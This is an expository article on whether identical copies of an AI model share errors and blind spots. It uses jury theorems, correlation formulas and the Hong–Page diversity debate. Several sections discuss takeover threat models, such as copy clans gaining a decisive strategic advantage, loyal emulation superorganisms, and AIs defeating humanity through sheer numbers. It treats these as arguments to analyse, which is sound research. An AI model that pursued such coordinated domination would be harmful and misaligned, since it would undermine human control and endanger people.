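# Shared errors and blind spots among identical AI copies

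## The claim that identical copies fail together

Once a developer has trained an artificial intelligence model, thousands of people can use it at the same time, and a single operator can run thousands of copies on one project. Writers on the future of AI have often supposed that such a workforce would coordinate better than any human organization, because its members would have the same abilities and perhaps the same aims. The objection is that the copies would also make the same mistakes and tend to overlook the same things, and an opponent who learns how to beat one may be able to beat them all.

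### What a copy is

A modern language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer adjusts them during training and then freezes them. To write a reply, the software uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A session ordinarily doesn't change the weights, so a model that has just spent six hours on a problem starts its next session with no memory of that work unless someone provides notes from it.

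A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Two copies of the same model share every weight, so only three things can make them behave differently. Their input may differ, for example if one has read a contract and the other a set of accounts. Their instructions may differ, such as when an operator asks one to write a plan and the other to find flaws in it. Even with the same input and instructions, they may differ by chance, because a different word early in a response affects all the words after it.

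However, the weights limit how much chance can vary the copies' answers. If the weights lead a model to one particular wrong answer 95 times in 100, about 950 of a thousand copies will give that answer, and it will win a vote among them. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it a little more on new material. This changes the weights, so the resulting models are closely related to the original but are not strictly copies.

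A blind spot is a kind of error that a reasoner makes and then fails to notice when it checks its own work. If a copy makes a random error, another copy will often get the point right, and the first may well catch the mistake on rereading. Running more copies does not help reveal a blind spot, because each one makes the same error and misses it on review.

### Why numbers might matter

The best-known case for copies is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes collective superintelligence, one route to superhuman ability, in which many smaller intellects together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Human groups fall short of this partly because communication takes time and effort, and partly because their members play status games, hide things and pursue their own interests. Bostrom supposes that a "copy clan", a group of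 identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the second problem. He also imagines a billion copies merging their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes these advantages in more detail. Raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars, and the child usually takes two or three decades to begin productive work, while a digital worker needs only hardware to run on. Members of a large human group are tempted to leave the common work to others, but copies without self-interest would need no policing. Copies would also misunderstand one another less, because misunderstandings arise when people attach different concepts to the same word. A participant in the 2024 forum discussion *We are headed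 into an extreme compute overhang* made much the same argument about present-day neural networks, saying that any copy can understand text that another produces and that a single fine-tune can be applied to every copy.

Developers could run very many copies of a model, because training it takes far more computation than running it. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2022 blog post that *Counting AGIs* quotes, pointed out that whoever builds the first human-level system could use the training computers to run copies of it. The forum post *How large of an army could you make* gives a formula for the amount of work the copies could do. If training took X computation over Z days, and one copy needs Y computation to do a year's work, the hardware supplies X/Z of computation a day, enough for X/(YZ) years of work. For 2050, a central forecast for transformative AI at the time, the post estimates about a million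 copies, each running at a hundred times human speed. Together they would do some 274,000 years of work every day, compared with the 547 that the post credits to all human research on AI capabilities. The post's 80 percent interval spans three to six orders of magnitude, but even the low end would be a formidable workforce, provided that each copy's work adds to that of the others.

The proviso matters a great deal in arguments about a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a sceptical reconstruction of his book, makes the likelihood of such an advantage the second premise of the book's argument. Bostrom thinks an AI would be well placed to get one, in part because an organization with perfectly loyal members can keep long-range plans secret and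 has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Karnofsky assumes less, arguing that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. Armies and governments also err, so the fact that copies sometimes err together is hardly a complete objection to either argument. How serious the objection is depends on how much shared errors reduce the competence that many copies would otherwise provide.

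The relevant competence is collective strategic competence, meaning how well a group plans and acts against opponents who adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists strategic competence among the conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by autonomous AI, alongside capability, autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards. Success at research or programming is imperfect evidence of this competence, because an opponent in a conflict looks for the situation that the group handles worst, whereas a correct proof stays correct.

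Bostrom himself writes that collective intelligence does best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and verify separately, and he suspects that some strategic thinking may not divide this way. His doubt concerns loosely connected collectives, and copies that constantly pool their memories might form something tighter. But the doubt doesn't depend on shared errors, and it applies to strategic thinking, the activity for which having many copies is supposed to matter.

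### Two claims in one objection

People who raise the objection often conflate two claims. One is that copies lack the varied judgment that lets a mixed group catch its members' mistakes. The other is that copies share weaknesses, so an opponent who finds one in any copy can use it against all of them.

Identical copies can fail together because their judgment doesn't vary, even when nobody is trying to fool them. For example, a thousand copies auditing a company's books could all miss the same false entry. A shared weakness can also be dangerous in copies that almost never err on ordinary cases, because an opponent can choose the cases where they fail. Researchers have shown that programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level lose to certain odd strategies. High average accuracy therefore partly addresses the worry about judgment but does little to address the worry about exploitation.

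The remedies also differ. When copies lack varied judgment, an outside check can make up for it, such as a test that the code must pass, an experiment or a human reviewer. These checks don't protect copies during a negotiation or a cyberattack, when they have to respond before any reviewer has looked. In those situations, the copies must find their shared weakness before the opponent does, or behave unpredictably enough to hide it.

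### Varied judgment: the history of the argument

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is an early and thorough treatment of cooperation among copies of emulations, software that would reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. An operator would save the state of a worker at its most alert, copy that saved state for each task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Extensive testing of the original would establish its loyalties, and regular deletion would stop any copy from living long enough to change its values. Shulman suggests that one saved state could staff an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force in this way.

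Shulman does not discuss shared errors, but the scheme is relevant to them. The reset that keeps copies' loyalties constant also erases anything a copy has learned that might have led it to see a matter differently. Using resets to keep copies reliably united therefore also reduces the variety among them.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a system that allows only brief copies of one central mind would have "greatly reduced innovation", because copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also denied that common values bring much coordination by themselves: "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination."

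Hanson worries about lost adaptation rather than undetected mistakes, so at most he anticipates the claim about judgment. He expects that in a labor market of emulations, all the workers in a given range of tasks would be copies of one intensively trained individual, and he grants that this would help them coordinate a little better. But he sees no reason for the benefit to extend to a whole civilization.

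In his book, Bostrom discusses Shulman's superorganisms and admits that a group copied from one template would have a narrower range of skills than its rivals. He suggests branching the template, so that one copy learns accounting and another electrical engineering. The group would then have "diverse skills" but not "diverse talents", and he adds that maximum diversity might require more than one template. He also concedes that a superorganism is defined by commitment to a common goal, which does not strictly require copies. If different minds could be given the same goal, a group could be unified without losing variety, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably.

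*Superintelligence 5*, from Katja Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*, compares a large group of minds with one mind that runs much faster. The fast mind seems able to do anything the group can, with a possible exception. Groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, which makes their thinking more productive. Identical copies with identical information lack that variety, so on this comparison a thousand of them are more like one very fast thinker than a thousand colleagues.

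A commenter under *How large of an army could you make* objected that each person learns from a tiny and unique part of what there is to learn, while copies of a model all learned from the same material. The commenter therefore expected the copies to think alike and to be no more creative than a single AI with more bandwidth. The poster called this a good point and gave three replies. First, a million copies of the poster would still get a great deal done. Second, a model that has learned from the writing of billions of people might hold all their ways of thinking in latent form, and so be more creative than an average person. Third, copies could diverge if each had its own memory and learned from different data and different parts of the problem.

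These replies vary in strength. The first is surely right about work that splits into many small jobs, but the commenter had not denied it. The appeal to latent ways of thinking is more interesting, but it describes only a capacity, and a group needs the right alternative to come up when the usual one fails. Experiments can test whether role instructions or random variation can bring it out. Divergence through memory is plausible and familiar from human careers. People arguing about hypothetical clones of the mathematician John von Neumann have made the same argument. In their example, a von Neumann who wants to build a chemical factory makes a dozen copies, has one study chemical engineering and another accounting, and they plan the factory together. This gives the copies different facts, but leaves open whether they would reason differently from the same facts. The more freely they diverge,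 the weaker Shulman's guarantee that they still want the same thing.

Sotala suggests another solution, which is for a digital mind to rewrite the heuristics that mislead it. He notes that human organizations use peer review to combat bias but also create biases of their own, such as groupthink, and a digital mind might do better. Rewriting its heuristics would help with biases the mind had identified, but to find a blind spot it would need a clue from someone or something else.

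### Shared weakness: a thinner record

The claim that an opponent can exploit the same weakness in every copy has a shorter history in these debates. The general idea is old and well known in farming, where one disease can destroy a field of genetically identical plants. But neither Shulman nor Sotala raises it, and Hanson does not use it against Shulman, though it would have helped his argument. Sienicki and Sienicki come close when they warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. They are discussing a society that relies on AI, however, and do not apply the point to copies in a contest.

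Replies to the claim are mostly implicit in the arguments for using copies. If one fine-tune can reach every copy, so can a repair, and the pooled memories Bostrom describes would let the first victim of a trick warn the others within the hour. Human armies spread such lessons much more slowly. The warning helps only if the first victim recognizes that it has been tricked, which a blind spot may prevent, and if knowing about the trick is enough to resist it. The copies would also need to survive the first use of the trick.

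Backups do not protect identical copies from a shared flaw, because restoring the saved state also restores the flaw. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation destroys 90 percent of a superorganism's members. The superorganism could replace them by running new copies on new hardware. That would work against an enemy who destroys machines, but an enemy who had found a flaw in the mind itself could exploit it in the new copies too.

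### What could settle it

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Mathematical theory can show how quickly extra copies stop helping when their errors are correlated, but the strength of that correlation in an actual model has to be measured. Experiments in which copies vote or review one another's answers test for the missing judgment, mostly on questions with known solutions, and comparisons with teams of different models indicate how much variety would help. Attacks on game programs and contests against prepared opponents test for shared weakness, but in settings narrower than politics or war. People share errors too, so research on human groups and intelligence failures provides a baseline. Large teams of copies at work come closest to the situation in dispute, but shared errors are hardest to distinguish there from the other things that can go wrong in a big project.

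## How shared error cancels the advantage of numbers

The usual argument that large groups judge better than small ones goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published it in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between a right answer and a wrong one. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half and does not depend on whether the other members are right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 65 percent of the time with three members, 75 percent with 11, and about 98 percent with 101. With 1,001 members, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

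Copies of an AI model meet the requirement of equal ability better than any human jury. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), explain that a human group may add weaker members as it grows, which can make its majority less reliable. Copies of a model are all equally able, however many are added. But the copies are not independent. Voters who never communicate can still err together if something influences all of them, such as shared evidence, language or methods. Copies in separate sessions may never communicate, but the same weights produce all their answers.

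Dietrich and List (2004) proved, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below certainty. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror finds the hair convincing. Extra jurors help only by correcting one another's misreadings of the evidence, so they can't fix this error. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty, and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit, should expect the eleventh to do the same. Identical AI copies also share weights, which work much like a second body of shared evidence, since every copy has absorbed whatever was wrong or missing in the training.

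Some kinds of dependence do less damage. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion still holds as the group grows without limit, if the correlation between votes is small enough. Dietrich and List describe his jurors as influenced by a few dominant schools of thought, and in such models correlation usually slows the approach to certainty without preventing it. That is reassuring for a group whose new members bring new influences, but a new copy belongs to the same school as all the others, so adding it does not lower the average correlation.

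Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly on two-thirds of yes-or-no questions and a 20 percent chance on the other third, which contain some trap. Its average accuracy is 60 percent, the same as that of the jurors above. If 101 copies vote, the majority will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong, for a total of about 67 percent, compared with 98 percent if their errors were independent. Adding another thousand copies would not raise the score.

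Voting can even lower accuracy. A second model might always be right on a third of the questions and be right 40 percent of the time on the rest. It also averages 60 percent, but a majority vote of 101 copies gets only about 35 percent of the questions right, because on most questions each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition rules this out by requiring that the voters' chance of being right is above 50 percent by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50 percent by the same margin. The first model meets this condition, but the second doesn't. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a vote among copies will help.

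### How many independent judgments a group is worth

The effect of shared error is simple to calculate when judges estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a project or the size of an enemy force. Suppose each judge's error has the same variance v, the standard measure of how widely a number is spread around its average, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. In the variance of the sum of n errors, the judges' own variances add up to nv, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of judges contributes another ρv, because errors that go together reinforce one another. The total is nv(1+(n−1)ρ). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves v(1+(n−1)ρ)/n.

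The average of k independent judges would have variance v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of judgments:

k = n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

When n is large, k approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Number of judges | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

A thousand judges are thus worth about ten independent ones when ρ is 0.1 and about two when it is 0.5. The ceiling exists because averaging removes the part of the error that is unique to each judge but not the part they all share. At ρ = 0.1, just nine judges are worth five independent ones, half the maximum that any number could reach.

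The formula is much older than language models. Survey statisticians use it because people from the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing a whole household yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found that a set of experts or other sources with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources, and they described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, count lines of reasoning that do not duplicate one another, which they call "effective channels". In their experiments, two differing agents could match 16 identical ones.

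*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the survey formula to repeated answers from a single model. Bay and Yearick note that the formula measures how precisely an average estimates a quantity, not how often a vote is right. For both imaginary models above, ρ is exactly one-third, so any number of copies of either is worth at most three independent judgments. Yet a vote among copies of one model is right on 67 percent of questions, while a vote among copies of the other is right on 35 percent.

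Bay and Yearick also separate two effects that ρ can combine, differences in difficulty between questions and dependence between copies answering the same question. Copies err together across a set of questions mainly because some questions are harder for the model than others. On any one question, their answers are independent draws from the same distribution. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of a small model on the same problems, the correlation that remained within a problem was about 0.0007. So copies do not cause one another's errors, and isolating them more strictly would change nothing, because the model's tendency to err on a given question is set before any copy starts.

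Shared error cancels the advantage of numbers when many copies judge the same thing. If a thousand copies each translate a different document, they still produce a thousand translations, but a shared error appears as the same mistranslated phrase in all of them.

### Group error and diversity

When a group averages its members' numerical guesses, uniformity also makes the group less accurate for a given level of individual error. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, states the underlying identity as crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Each error is a squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the members' guesses from the group's guess. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), and Scott Page, a social scientist, popularized it in writing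 about human teams.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their average guess is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual guesses are 25, 5 and 20 away from 105, and the squares of these distances average 350. Subtracting 350 from 375 gives the group's squared error of 25, which matches the identity.

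The proof splits each member's difference from the truth into its difference from the group's guess plus the group's difference from the truth. Squaring these sums and averaging them leaves diversity plus group error. The cross terms cancel because the members' differences from their average add up to zero.

If three copies of the best guesser replace the three people and all say 110, the average individual error falls from 375 to 100, but diversity falls to zero and the group's error rises from 25 to 100. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. Their networks always give the same output for the same input, whereas copies of a language model vary by chance, so a group of copies will show some diversity as the identity defines it. But if the copies' guesses scatter around 110, the scatter raises their average error by exactly the amount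 that averaging removes, and the group still ends up at 110.

Page's slides also give a formula for a group's expected squared error, B² + V/n + C(n−1)/n, where B is the members' average bias, V their average variance and C the average covariance between pairs. Only V/n vanishes as n grows. The correlation ρ captures the shared error in the covariance term but not the bias. If judges guess 10 too high on average and their errors are otherwise independent, ρ is zero, but the group's average still tends to be 10 too high however many judges are added. A low correlation is therefore less reassuring than the effective-number formula suggests.

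The identity is easy to misuse, though. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) mainly criticizes a different, more ambitious theorem about diversity, but it also criticizes this identity. One reason for caution is that changing a guess to increase diversity can also increase average error. If the third person in the example guesses 200 instead of 125, diversity rises from 350 to 2,600, but the group's error also rises, from 25 to 900. The identity holds for every set of guesses, but it doesn't imply that a more varied group is better. It implies only that among groups with the same average individual error, the more varied group has the smaller group error.

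### Questions that defeat every member

Correlation between pairs can hide the case that matters most to a group, which is the question that nobody gets right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes it with a common-shock model. A share π of questions defeats every member at once. On the rest, each member errs independently with probability a. The all-fail rate, meaning the share of questions on which all m members are wrong, is then

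π + (1−π)a^m

As the number of members m grows, a^m shrinks towards zero but π stays the same. If all members fail together on 5 percent of questions (π), and each fails independently on 30 percent of the rest (a), a single member is wrong on 33.5 percent of questions. Three members are all wrong on 7.6 percent, and ten are all wrong on just over 5 percent. Adding more members cannot bring the rate below 5 percent. If the ten members had the same individual error rate but fully independent errors, they would all be wrong on about two questions in 100,000.

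For these numbers the correlation between any two members is only about 0.1, low enough that someone choosing a team might ignore it. Even exact pairwise figures don't determine how often the whole team fails together. Suppose two teams of three each answer four questions. In team A, all three members fail on one question, and a different member fails alone on each of the others. In team B, nobody fails on one question, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both teams, every member is wrong on two of the four questions and any two members are wrong together on exactly one, so the error rates match and the pairwise correlations are all zero. But the all-fail rate is 25 percent for team A and zero for team B.

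Chen proves that in any group of three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together, so that rate has to be measured by counting the questions that every model missed. On one set of mathematics problems, 67 models that Chen tested all missed the same 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate that a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted.

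The all-fail rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, limits the accuracy of any method that returns one member's answer. Such methods include majority voting and routing, which sends each question to the member most likely to answer it correctly. If the all-fail rate is 5 percent, none of them can be right more than 95 percent of the time. The limit does not apply to a team that assembles a new answer from the correct parts of several wrong ones.

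For copies of one model, π is the share of questions that the model would never get right, however often it tried. For a mixed team, π is the share that no model in the team would ever get right, so adding a different model can lower π but cannot raise it. Adding a weak model can still make the team's vote less accurate, because it can help to outvote a better model.

### Producing a right answer and picking it out

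If enough copies attempt a question outside π, at least one will answer it correctly. Bay and Yearick use "coverage" for the share of questions with at least one right answer, and distinguish it from "selection", the group's ability to pick out that answer. Coverage equals one minus the all-fail rate and keeps rising as copies are added, but selection by vote soon stops improving.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten copies have an 89 percent chance of producing the right answer at least once, and fifty copies are almost certain to. But a vote among many copies settles on the model's most common answer, which here is wrong. With a hundred copies, the right answer has a negligible chance of winning the vote, while a single copy would be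 right 20 percent of the time. In Bay and Yearick's data on a small model, at least one of 256 attempts was right for 88 percent of problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45 percent.

Choosing the most common answer can work even when each copy is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the vote will find the right one. Condorcet's requirement that members be right more than half the time applies when there are two possible answers, and it can be relaxed when errors scatter among many. The vote is at risk when the model makes the same error repeatedly.

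Coverage also climbs more slowly than the example suggests, because real questions vary in difficulty. When every question is equally hard, each additional copy removes a constant fraction of the remaining failures. Bay and Yearick show that failures can decline more slowly, as a power of the number of copies, when the model almost never solves some of the questions. Under one plausible setting of their model, each halving of the remaining failures takes four times as many copies. Running hundreds of thousands of copies on such questions might be worthwhile, but only if there is a way to recognize a correct answer.

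Running many copies regains most of its advantage in any domain with a reliable way to check answers. With a program that verifies mathematical proofs, for example, a team can run ten thousand copies, discard 9,999 failures and keep the one proof that passes. The team's accuracy then equals its coverage, the share of problems that at least one copy solves, and the modest agreement among the copies no longer matters. The model's blind spots slow the work without making the result wrong, as long as at least one attempt avoids them.

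The checker has to be very good when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, it will accept about ten right answers and about ten wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. A finite set of software tests is an imperfect checker, because faulty code can pass all of them. Strategic plans are harder to check, since often the only real test of a plan is to carry it out. If another copy of the model does the checking, it may accept far more than 1 percent of the wrong answers, because the wrong answers the model produces most often are likely to be the ones it also accepts.

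## Different information and different ways of reasoning

When copies have no reliable outside check, how well they can correct one another's errors depends on where those errors come from. Suppose many copies of a model estimate how many working tanks an army has, and each copy reads a different batch of field reports. Some batches suggest too many tanks and others too few, so these errors tend to cancel when the copies average their estimates. But suppose the army has put out rubber decoys, and the model tends to mistake them for tanks. Then the copies' estimates run too high whichever reports they read, and averaging doesn't correct the error.

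These copies have informational diversity because they hold different facts, but they lack diversity of reasoning because any of them would tend to draw the same conclusions from the same reports. A group of human analysts might have both, since some would mistake decoys for tanks and others would mistake real tanks for decoys.

### Bias and noise

Write each copy's estimate as the truth plus a bias b plus private noise. The bias is the same for every copy. The noise differs from copy to copy, averages zero and has variance σ². Averaging n estimates shrinks only the noise, so the group's expected squared error is

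b² + σ²/n

Unlike the copies, n different reasoners each have their own bias. If these biases are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, they behave like a second source of noise, and the group's expected squared error is (τ² + σ²)/n. In the table, b and τ are 2 tanks and σ is 10 tanks.

| Estimates averaged | Copies sharing a bias of 2 | Reasoners with independent biases |
|---|---|---|
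| 1 | 104 | 104 |
| 10 | 14 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| No limit | 4 | 0 |

With ten members each, the two groups perform similarly. The gap grows when the groups are large, which is where copies are supposed to have their advantage. Since 104/26 is 4, an unlimited number of copies is only as accurate as 26 varied reasoners. In general, unlimited copies are as accurate as 1 + σ²/τ² varied reasoners, where σ is the noise and τ is the bias, so the result depends heavily on which kind of error is larger. With a bias of 10 and noise of 2, the formula gives 1.04, so two varied reasoners would be more accurate than any number of copies.

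This is the ceiling 1/ρ again. If the model's bias varies from question to question with a spread of 2, the errors of two copies have a correlation ρ of 4/104, or about 0.04, so the ceiling is 104/4 = 26. The comparison favors the varied group, however, because it leaves out any bias its members share. If they all tended to overestimate by one tank, the group's squared error could never fall below 1.

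Copies should be good at removing the noise because they can send one another complete notes, whereas human groups often fail to share what their members know. But sharing everything may also do harm. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated groups whose members differed either in ability or in knowledge. When abilities differed, mixing unlike members worked best throughout. When knowledge differed, groups did best in the long run if neighbors knew similar things, because this preserved differences across the network. A team of copies that merged its memories every hour, as Bostrom imagined, might soon lose the only diversity it had.

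New information can sometimes correct the copies' reasoning. If one copy finds an invoice for rubber tanks in its batch of reports, it may start looking for decoys and tell the others to do the same. This depends on the invoice existing, a copy reading it, and that copy seeing why it matters.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) argue, in the widely cited paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, that diversity of reasoning can matter more than skill. They model problem solving as a search. Each solver improves a proposed solution until they get stuck, then hands it to the next member of the team. The team stops only when all its members are stuck at the same solution.

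An example adapted from Álvaro Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* shows the idea. Four engine designs are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Anna can turn the 25-point design into the 50-point one and the 75-point design into the 100-point one, but she sees no way to improve the 50-point design. Ben can improve only that one, to 75. Across the four possible starting designs, Anna alone averages 75 points and Ben alone about 69. Any number of Annas taking turns would also average 75. Anna and Ben together always reach 100, even from the 25-point design, where neither would get past 50 alone. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this superadditivity and distinguishes it from portfolio effects, where a group gains by spreading its risk.

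The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, and that a solver who is stuck gains nothing by trying again. Every solver gets stuck short of the best solution from some starting point, but some other solver in the population can always make progress from there. The theorem also assumes that one solver is better on average than all the others. Given these assumptions, Hong and Page conclude that, for suitable group sizes, a randomly drawn team will outperform a team of the same size made up of the best solvers from a larger random draw.

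In Hong and Page's proof, the random team becomes almost certain to contain every kind of solver as it grows, so it can't get stuck. The losing team is made up of the top performers from a larger pool. As that pool grows, the team fills with copies of the single best solver, which does get stuck. They describe the exact duplication as an artifact of their simplified version, and write that in a more general version the best solvers are similar rather than identical.

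They also ran simulations in which each of 2,000 positions on a circle had a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver followed a rule of three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher value. With jumps of up to 12 places, teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53 and teams of the ten best averaged 92.56. In a typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random lowered individual ability very little. A population with larger differences in skill would be a harder test.

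### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated, because solvers can switch endlessly between two designs of equal value without improving anything. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good repairs the theorem, but she considers the repaired version trivial. It amounts to the claim that a team that includes the best solver along with everyone else, and can always finish the task, beats a team of duplicates that can't.

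Thompson also argues that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because it needs an unlimited supply of duplicates. She imagines an employer with six applicants who picks 50 workers by throwing a die 50 times, then picks another 50 by throwing it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results, which are all the same person. This is absurd for people, but an operator who finds the best available model and runs 50 copies of it does something similar. Thompson notes that algorithms, unlike people, can be exact duplicates of one another. Her objection to applying the theorem to hiring is therefore a reason to take it more seriously for AI copies.

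Romaniega's other objection applies better to AI copies. The model assumes that ten copies of a solver do exactly what one does, so they can't divide the work. She objects that, if this were true, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would make no more progress on a hard problem than one. Copies of a language model can split a problem into parts, continue from one another's drafts and try different approaches by chance. The assumption holds for them only at a blind spot, where nearly every copy mistakes an unfinished solution for a finished one, as Anna does at 50 points.

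The theorem also assumes that all solvers can correctly judge which of two solutions is better, so its result concerns only how well a team finds solutions, not how well it chooses among them. In a real team, Ben might produce the 75-point design and fail to persuade a majority of Annas that it was an improvement.

Page replied in a statement printed in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*. He considered the missing assumption a technicality because exact ties have zero probability when values are random. He wrote that the conditions are strong because the random team must always win under them, and that one can also write down conditions under which ability wins. He thought the simulations, which fall outside the theorem's conditions, showed that diverse teams win in many other cases too. Thompson had reproduced the simulation's result but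 interpreted it differently. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to democracies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a partial answer: random teams tend to be more varied than expert teams when many search methods are available and the problem is rugged enough, meaning that similar solutions can differ sharply in value.

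*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research that found diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on difficult technical problems. Judging an enemy's strength looks more like estimating a quantity than solving a technical problem, so success at mathematics may make uniform teams look better suited to strategy than they are.

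Before stating their theorem, Hong and Page observe that a team can get stuck only at a solution where every member is stuck. This is the soundest part of their work, and it requires neither unlimited duplicates nor probability theory. It is the counterpart of the all-fail rate. Adding another copy to a team of identical copies removes a sticking point only if chance or a different input gets the new copy past it.

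### Signals that differ by chance and by interpretation

Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, distinguish signals that the world generates with some random error, like readings from several thermometers, from signals that people produce by interpreting a situation. It is reasonable to start by assuming that errors in generated signals are independent, but that assumption is unlikely to hold for interpreted signals. When people's interpretations are independent of one another, their correctness is negatively correlated, so they are wrong together less often than they would be if their errors were independent.

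A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a mine is dangerous if it contains gas or has weak supports, and each fault occurs independently in half of all mines. One inspector checks only for gas and another only for weak supports, and each calls a mine dangerous only if they find the fault they check for. Each is right about three mines in four. They are never both wrong, because the gas inspector is wrong only when a mine has weak supports but no gas, and the supports inspector is wrong only when it has gas but no weak supports. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one mine in 16. Two copies that both check only for gas would be wrong together about one mine in four.

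An operator could give the two inspectors' instructions to two copies and get the whole benefit. Copies with the same weights can therefore interpret things differently, if whoever writes the instructions knows what to divide up between them. But if mines also flood and nobody thinks of flooding, both copies will pass a flooded mine.

### Asking one person twice

The closest human equivalent to consulting two copies is asking one person twice. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger for people who made the second guess three weeks later.

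*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) is a far larger test, using 1.2 million guesses from three contests at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated the number of objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass. Averaging ten guesses from one person was as good as averaging single guesses from about 1.6 to 2 people. An unlimited number of guesses from one person would have matched single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

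Part of that gain came from people learning between guesses. Without that learning, unlimited guesses from one person were worth about 1.5 people. By the formula 1 + σ²/τ², this means the variance of people's personal biases was about twice the variance of their noise. The tank example gave 26 because its noise was much larger than its bias.

Waiting between guesses helped, as the correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. Even so, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that unlimited guesses from one person, with unlimited delays, would not quite have matched guesses from two people. The delay effect is also uncertain, since an earlier preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment did not find it.

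A copy that starts a new session without memory resembles a person after a very long delay, except that the person reads, talks and changes in the meantime, while the copy's weights stay the same. The human figure can't be applied directly to models, because the ratio of noise to bias differs between tasks and presumably between models.

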